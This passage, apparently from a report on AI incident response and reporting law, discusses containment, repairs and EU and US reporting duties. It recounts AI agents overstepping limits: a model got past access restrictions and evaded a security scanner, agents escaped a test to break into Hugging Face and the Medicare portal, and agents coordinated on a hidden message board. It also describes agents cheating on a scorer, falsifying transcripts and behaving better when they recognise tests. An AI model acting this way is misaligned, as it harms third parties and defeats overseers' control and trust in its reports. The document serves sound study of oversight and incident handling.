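Suppose both versions make a serious error in 5% of real tasks but never in tasks they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the test cases, its measured error rate will be 4%. If the new version recognises 80%, its measured rate will be 1%. The update will appear to have cut serious errors by three quarters, although users will see no improvement.

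Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by using recorded tasks from real work, with personal data replaced by realistic substitutes. They can also compare the error rate in tests with that in a graded sample of live tasks. A much higher live rate is a reason to investigate, but it may mean only that the test cases are easier. Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that a task looks like a test. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test, because written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer.

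### Changes that need new approval

In the European Union, some updates to high-risk systems will also require a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider, or in some cases an outside body, carries out the first assessment before release. Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

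If the provider of a hiring system later adapts it to decide which employees to dismiss, and the original assessment did not cover this change of purpose, the modification is substantial. A routine model replacement is harder to classify. On the wording of the definition, it isn't substantial if the provider planned it in the original assessment. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether the new model affects compliance. Regression tests would supply much of the evidence, but the definition gives no figure for how many newly broken cases would count. A provider that builds on another company's model may not know that the model has changed.

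Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan when they apply to market a medical device. For AI software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

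For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many fractures as the old one at every hospital in the test, without raising more false alarms. If an update failed at one hospital, the maker could not release it under the plan, even if its average result across hospitals had improved. Such a plan works for changes that the maker can describe in advance and test against a clear standard, but it is less suitable for a general-purpose model whose supplier changes many abilities at once. Neither arrangement would have covered OpenAI's sycophancy update, because a general chatbot is not a medical device or, in ordinary use, a high-risk system.

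## Containing a failure and repairing the system

When testing misses a fault, the operator usually has to act before anyone knows the cause. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early framework for doing so, adapted from the way computer security teams respond to break-ins. It separates containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the underlying problem. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the company can contain the problem by closing the account. Remediation takes longer, because the company has to change the model or its safeguards so that nobody else gets the same help.

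O'Brien and colleagues wrote about catastrophic risks from the most capable models. They illustrated their advice with invented cases, so they had no evidence of how well it works. The order of their steps also suits smaller failures.

### The order of work

Suppose an employee asks the small firm's office assistant to send a client "the Q3 cost file". The assistant attaches a spreadsheet of all 20 employees' salaries, the employee approves the message, and the client writes back to say that it is the wrong file. The firm would then take these steps:

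1. Judge how serious the failure is and whether it could happen again. The leak is serious for the staff, and the assistant sends several messages outside the firm every day.
2. Stop the harm. The firm withdraws the assistant's permission to send outside messages, leaves its calendar and drafting tools on, and asks the client to delete the file.
3. Preserve the evidence by copying the trace, the files and the current instructions.
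4. Tell the people affected, in this case the 20 employees.
5. Find the causes.
6. Repair the system.
7. Retest it, both on the task that failed and on tasks that used to work.
8. Restore access in stages, for example to a few known addresses before everyone else.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no standard severity scale, so the firm needs its own written one. Containment can destroy evidence. If someone deletes the salary spreadsheet from the shared folder, nobody can later check what the assistant found there. Withdrawing a permission stops the harm just as fast and leaves everything else in place.

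A provider with thousands of customers has to decide whom to tell first. O'Brien and colleagues would start with customers whose own services affect people's safety, and offer them a replacement system in the same message. The provider can tell individual subscribers later, by email or public notice.

### Finding the causes of one failure

In the invented case, the trace shows that the assistant found two files with "Q3 costs" in their names, opened one and attached it. The text it retrieved included the column heading "Annual salary". Overlooking that heading is a cognitive error in the scheme of Ezell and colleagues. They regard such errors as the most immediate causes of an incident, but trace them back to system and contextual factors.

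Two contextual factors contributed to the failure. The assistant cannot open the personnel folder, but someone had saved a copy of the salary file outside it. The request also did not name an exact file. The system factors were a standing instruction to finish tasks without asking questions and an approval request that showed the attachment's name but not its contents.

The firm can test these explanations by rerunning the task with a dummy email tool and changing one factor at a time. Suppose the assistant picks the wrong file in 10 of 50 reruns. The errors drop to zero when the salary file is removed, and to two when the instructions tell the assistant to ask which file the user means. Moving the file prevents more errors in this test but protects only that file, and the next misplaced document would cause the same problem. The new instruction covers many more cases, so the firm should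 do both and add a preview to the approval request.

As with updates, the rarer the failure, the more failure-free runs the firm needs before it can trust the repair. It needs about 14 if the old set-up fails in 20% of runs, and about 300 if the old set-up fails in 1%.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and context are sometimes hard to separate, and that changing either one may fix the same cause. Here the firm could train staff to name files exactly, or tell the assistant to ask which file they mean. Instructing the assistant is safer because it doesn't depend on 20 people remembering a rule.

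### Comparing the repairs

O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, with shutdown as the last option. An operator can combine these measures. The table compares six common repairs and gives rough times for an operator that has prepared.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a permission | Minutes | One tool or action | Tasks that need the tool stop, and an agent may look for another route |
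| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Every session that uses them | The model may ignore them, or change unrelated answers |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Whatever passes through it | It blocks some legitimate work and misses unfamiliar cases |
| Roll back | Hours to a day | Everything the update changed | Useful changes disappear and old faults return |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | Every use of the new version | Other answers may break, so the provider must test everything again |
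| Withdraw the product | Minutes to hours | Every user | Everything that depends on it stops |

A fast repair can limit harm while a slower one is under way. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce flattery before it finished rolling back to an earlier version. A rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model deceives its developer to obtain more computing power, and the developer refuses to restore earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour. Retraining can also leave a fault in place, because it often steers a model away from a dangerous output without removing the ability to produce it.

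Safeguards can hinder people who are responding to an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in. According to The Stack, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its security team because the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team instead analysed more than 17,000 log entries with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that the team ran on its own computers.

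The independence that helped Hugging Face also means that a developer who has published a model's weights cannot cut permissions, change instructions, add filters or force a rollback on copies that other people run. The developer can publish a safer, retrained version and remove the old download page, but existing copies keep working and nobody has to replace them. An organisation that runs a copy can make most of these repairs itself, but this doesn't help if whoever runs the copy is causing the harm. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their framework and advise developers of the most capable models to keep control of access.

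### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to it. Earlier models had usually stopped at a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access so that it could follow the benchmark's instructions. In another case, it evaded a security scanner while trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its task.

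OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which the model had done badly. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Checking single actions had been inadequate because each step could look acceptable while the sequence produced a result the user would never have approved. OpenAI also made the sessions easier for users to inspect.

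OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

OpenAI gives no figures for the replay, and the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way the second time. The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The pause also came too late to undo the public submission. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. In this case, the leaked material was a harmless improvement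 in training small language models.

### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in a closed environment, without the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

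| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a test run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and take it offline |
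| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the cybersecurity tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, connect them with the intrusion and inform Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

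Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts. OpenAI later added that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

The early July response shows how a competent repair can miss the cause. Responders preserved the service's storage, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaws they had found and told the software's maker about the vulnerability. They treated the episode as a security fault in one service, but the agents were still trying to get out and found another way within about a day of the restart. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although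 other staff had seen signs of it in May and June. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response.

On 20 July OpenAI went much further to contain the failure. It blocked the test from running anywhere, cut the research environment's outgoing connections, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that every model in the research family had been shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. A company cannot be sure it has stopped a model without a complete list of where that model is running.

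Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat.

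METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers but agrees that the agents focused heavily on the scorer. The agents were guarding against a possible check on how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one.

The investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's own response and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says it flagged in its report any omission important to its conclusions. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. The agents being tested had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root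 cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious.

Ezell and colleagues' three types of cause all appear in this case. One system factor was a training run that OpenAI found had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. Another was that OpenAI's production safeguards and its monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The context included the impossible tasks and the message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One agent made a cognitive error when it accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation for an action it had just recognised as out of bounds.

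OpenAI's changes address each type. The company is isolating test environments more strictly, training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It also now requires reasoning monitors whenever it gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for customers and suggests that much of the danger came from running the tests without existing safeguards.

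### When to shut down, and who decides

Stopping a system that people depend on can itself do harm. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm per hour if it is real and the system keeps running, and *C* the harm per hour of switching the system off. Switching off does less expected harm when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Rehearsing a fallback lets people switch off a suspect AI system on much weaker evidence. Suppose an emergency call centre uses an AI system to rank calls. A suspected fault, if real, would dangerously delay six calls an hour, while switching to manual ranking would delay two. The centre should switch the system off if it puts the chance that the fault is real above one-third. If the staff have practised manual ranking and would delay only 0.3 calls an hour, the threshold falls to 5%. The calculation assumes that the delays are equally serious and that switching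 the system off ends the harm from the fault.

By this reasoning, the decision on 27 June to let the test run continue looks weak even without hindsight. Responders already had signs that agents were using the service in unapproved ways, and stopping the run would have delayed some research but affected nobody outside OpenAI. OpenAI has since made pausing the default for its most severe alerts, unless responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

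Emergencies can happen while managers are asleep, so many people should have the authority to stop a system. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to pause the work. In one of their invented cases, the head of a security team shuts a model down at 5 a.m. without waking the chief executive, because the written plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues would make restarting a system much harder than stopping it, requiring extensive testing and ideally outside reviewers. OpenAI is writing rules on who may stop an activity and who may approve restarting it.

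Commercial pressure discourages the use of that authority. A provider that shuts down a model loses money and perhaps customers, and the loss grows as more products rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exempting emergency shutdowns from contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, so that a provider isn't pressured to restore a dangerous model.

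A government may also make the decision. On Friday 12 June 2026, the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, adds that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day. Anthropic's other models had stayed available, but only businesses that had already tested their products with one of those models could switch to it that Friday evening.

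## Reporting incidents to authorities and the public

When one organisation repairs a fault in its AI system, others that run the same system can look for the fault only if someone tells them. A regulator can notice that a fault recurs across companies only if those companies report it. Whether they have to report it depends on how the law defines an incident. Definitions differ most on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

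### What counts as an incident

Sidhu and colleagues compare definitions from several sources, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI Incident Database (a public collection of cases), and SB 53, California's law on the most capable models.

| Source and term | What it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: "AI incident" | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Left out |
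| AI Incident Database: "AI incident" | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | Included |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Left out |
| SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain kinds of deception by a model | Only the deception |

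SB 53 has the narrowest definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) puts the upper end of that harm at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AI Act's definition is wider but vague. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of its terms are unclear.

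The small firm's office assistant sent 20 employees' salaries to a client, but the leak would have been a near miss if the employee had opened the attachment before approving the message. The AI Incident Database could accept either event. The OECD definition would probably cover the leak, as a breach of privacy rights, but not the near miss, even though both involve the same misplaced file and the same mistake by the assistant. An investigator could learn almost as much from the near miss, without anyone being harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

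The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which providers sign voluntarily, covers near misses. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), signatories draw on near misses to identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. These commitments concern what a provider tracks internally, so outsiders may never hear of a near miss.

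### Who has to report, and how fast

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since adopted their own. The table lists the main European and American reporting duties.

| Law | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | Start |
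|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | National authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | In practice, with the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
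| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents, as in SB 53 | State authorities | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected devices and software report exploited flaws and severe security incidents | The national computer security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | 11 September 2026 |

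General-purpose models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. The AI Act sets its threshold for these models at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

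The start date of Article 73 is less certain than it appears in the table. The Commission originally set out August 2026 as the date. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, but it is unclear whether the amendment also formally postponed Article 73. Since the article covers only high-risk systems, providers are unlikely to have to report incidents before the rules that define those systems apply.

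The guidance on Article 73 is also unsettled. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a consultation notice of 26 September 2025, offered draft guidance and a draft reporting template for comment until 7 November. The Commission's website still presented both as drafts on 30 May 2026, so a provider should check for a final version before relying on either. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination, which no single provider would recognise as its own incident.

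All these deadlines run from when a company learns of an event. Under Article 73, that means once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. According to Mondaq (2026), a manufacturer counts as aware under the Cyber Resilience Act once an initial assessment has given it reasonable certainty. A company that monitors its systems badly may therefore report an event months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

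According to CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), deployers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to both the provider and the authorities. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duty.

### Three events and the laws that catch them

The next table shows how these laws apply to a hiring tool that discriminates, a companion chatbot (an app people use for friendship or romance) implicated in a death, and an agent that enters a government portal without permission.

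| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool discriminates | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Possibly, if the tool uses a model with systemic risk | No | No |
| Companion chatbot implicated in a death | Usually no | Yes, if it uses such a model and probably contributed | Unlikely | No |
| Agent enters a government portal | Usually no | Disputed | Unlikely | Only if it exploited a flaw in a covered product, and perhaps not then |

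Discrimination in hiring breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, so it fits the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Hunton, another law firm, notes that the draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. The provider would have 15 days to report the incident. But a single unfair rejection is hard to recognize, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of applicants. The employer has the data for that comparison, but the provider may not. The provider probably has no duty to report under Article 73 until December 2027, and a tool already on the market by then may stay exempt for longer.

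A death fits the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and a companion chatbot is not normally one. Article 55 applies if the chatbot uses a model with systemic risk, but it places the duty to report on the model's provider, not on the company that runs the app. If these are different companies, the provider may never see the conversations. If the app uses a smaller model without systemic risk, nobody has a duty under Article 55. Causation is also hard to establish when a person had several reasons for despair. The American laws are unlikely to help, because they count a single death only if it follows from loss of control or tampering with the model's weights, and a chatbot giving terrible advice is not clearly a loss of control.

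If an agent enters a portal and reads files, the maker of the portal's software might have to report the flaw that let it in, even if nobody died and nothing was damaged. This is because the Cyber Resilience Act deals with product security. The duty covers flaws that a "malicious actor" is exploiting, and it is unclear whether that term includes an agent pursuing a test score. The Act is broader in another respect, because it counts an incident as severe even if it is only capable of weakening a product's ability to protect its data or functions.

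All three events can therefore fall outside every law in the table: the hiring tool if it runs on a small model before December 2027, the chatbot if it runs on a small model at any date, and the agent if the portal is outside Europe. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may still require a notice.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A hearing on the case followed on 6 October.

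*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after the discovery before emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

About two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew of the access. No reporting deadline would have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have. The remaining month was longer than every fixed deadline in the table, but none of those laws clearly applied. Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes, and they find that no escape so far has clearly met the state laws' definition.

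Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. A portal operator that keeps access logs for 60 days will have deleted the entries for 18 June by the middle of August, and will then have to rely on the company whose agent broke in to find out what the agent read. A first notice on the day of discovery would have needed only a few lines: the date and the portal, what OpenAI did not yet know, a request to preserve the logs, and the name of someone to call. Because a general inbox may go unread for days, a company that runs agents with internet access could keep a list of governments' security contacts.

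### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI told the European Commission about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face before it told the public. Anthropic did the same with its own break-ins, according to *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* in Financial Express, which relays Reuters. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because they disagree about whether it was a "serious incident" and whether the EU AI Act applies to models that are still being tested. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

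Unlike Herbosch, Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably did not meet the definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. But the Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

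Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and reaches real systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports two opposing views given to the broadcaster Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which the Commission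 likens to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. The Act could then cover a model that staff use for their work without it ever going on sale. This reading would not settle the Hugging Face case, because the agents were taking a test at the time.

TNW also points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, while the model chiefly responsible for the breach was never released. But the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the testing exemption looks like the weaker objection to treating this breach as reportable. The definition of a serious incident is the stronger one, since only non-binding documents extend it to a break-in without serious harm. Both objections would be stronger if an unreleased model had acted alone and affected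 nobody in the EU. The Medicare access would probably fall outside the Act even on the Commission's reading, because it affected nobody in the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and asked for more. The Office issued its first formal requests to model providers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requests are binding demands for information, not findings that anyone broke the law.

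On 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reports. The office later said the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Arnold and Llerena were more cautious in July. They concluded that only SB 53's category for deception could apply, and that each of its conditions was arguable. The test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, which favours reporting, but they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified transcripts strengthen the case for deception, but METR reported them 16 days after the hearing. The last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is still the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

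Arnold and Llerena also object that the law makes a company decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether to report, even though the report is meant to help answer those questions. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, or exposes a failure of safety measures, all of which a company can judge within days. After the breach, OpenAI itself called for a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

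### What a useful report contains

According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. That tells the authority that something happened, but not whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. They list questions that a report on the Hugging Face breach should answer. Adapted to other kinds of failure, their list would require a full report to cover:

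- what happened, when, how severe the harm was, and whether any of it continues
- which system was involved, with its version, permissions and active safeguards, and how it differed from the version the public can use
- the task, the instructions, and anything that rewarded the bad behaviour
- how and when the company noticed, and whether it had seen similar events before
- how long it took to stop the harm, and how difficult that was
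- who was affected, and when the company told them
- the repair, and the conditions for restarting the system
- what the company still does not know

Several of these answers have to come from the logs. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent that took it. It also recommends that authorities check that developers make the repairs they promise.

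When a company reports an incident, it has most reason to be vague about the events that came before it. If a report on the Hugging Face breach had started at 11 July, it would have described a sudden escape and left out the warnings that OpenAI had missed since May. For serious incidents and near misses, GovAI recommends independent investigations, which do not depend on the company's own account of what it knew.

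### Mandatory, voluntary and confidential reporting

The main argument for a legal duty to report incidents is that companies know far more about their systems' failures than governments do, and may prefer to keep it that way. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, they attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet. Google, for example, waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google disclosed the incident only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

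A reporting duty works only if it covers the right events and someone can check compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An authority that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents, whether none met the definition of a reportable incident, or whether companies failed to report them.

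Voluntary reports can cover events below the legal threshold. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the law required the report, because nobody has shown any serious harm. It still gave the Commission an early example of agents gathering on a public website. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly OpenAI acted.

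Companies object to the burden of reporting. Latham & Watkins calls the draft template for Article 73 extensive and the deadlines short. The burden would grow quickly if the law required a full report on every near miss. If the office assistant drafted five misdirected emails a week that staff caught in time, the firm using it would write about 250 reports a year. A thousand such firms would send the authority 250,000, few of them worth reading. The firms could instead send a yearly count of minor near misses and describe only the near misses that could have caused serious harm.

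Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice at first and a full report once they have dealt with the emergency, with periodic reports for events that need no urgent response. SB 53 already requires some periodic reporting, since large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

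Fear of liability is a harder obstacle to reporting, because an incident report gives regulators and claimants evidence against the company. A non-profit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Under the Code of Practice, signatories recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". That removes one reason for silence, but the facts in the report can still support a claim. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. A safe harbour that removed liability for the harm itself would be too generous, because a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting it. It would make more sense to protect the report, so that a company that discloses a near miss is no worse off than one that hides it, and to leave injured people free to sue.

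Aviation's near-miss reports suggest that people are more candid when reporting is confidential. The California Legislature exempted SB 53 incident reports from the state's public records law. In Europe, insiders can report anonymously to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions through the same channel, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves and cannot use it for complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.

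Confidentiality may keep other operators from ever learning of the fault. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share the lessons of an incident routinely across the industry. Some US state laws restrict what an agency may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena find these restrictions hard to justify when the federal government has most of the expertise on national security, though they accept that reports may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

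Different readers need different parts of a report. The authority needs the full version, including details that embarrass the company. Organisations that run the same system need to know within days how to recognise the fault and protect themselves, but they do not need the company's internal messages. The public can usually wait until a repair is available, because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers exploit it. People whose data or safety is at risk should be told sooner, since they may be able to protect themselves.

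## Using incident records to judge whether risk is rising

Once organisations have reported enough incidents, regulators and journalists can count them and ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The count alone cannot settle this, because it depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

The number of recorded incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use is more likely to cause harm, or because a larger share of incidents is recorded. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 100 to 200 in a year while uses rise from 1 million to 4 million. The recorded rate halves, from 100 per million uses to 50. If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, each use has become safer. But if that share fell from 10% to 5%, the actual number of incidents rose from 1,000 to 4,000, and the actual rate did not change. If the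 share fell from 10% to 2%, there were 10,000 incidents in the second year, and the actual rate rose to two and a half times what it was.

The share of incidents that get recorded can rise or fall. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that journalists may also cover fewer individual failures as AI becomes routine, and argues that under-reporting probably outweighs the extra attention.

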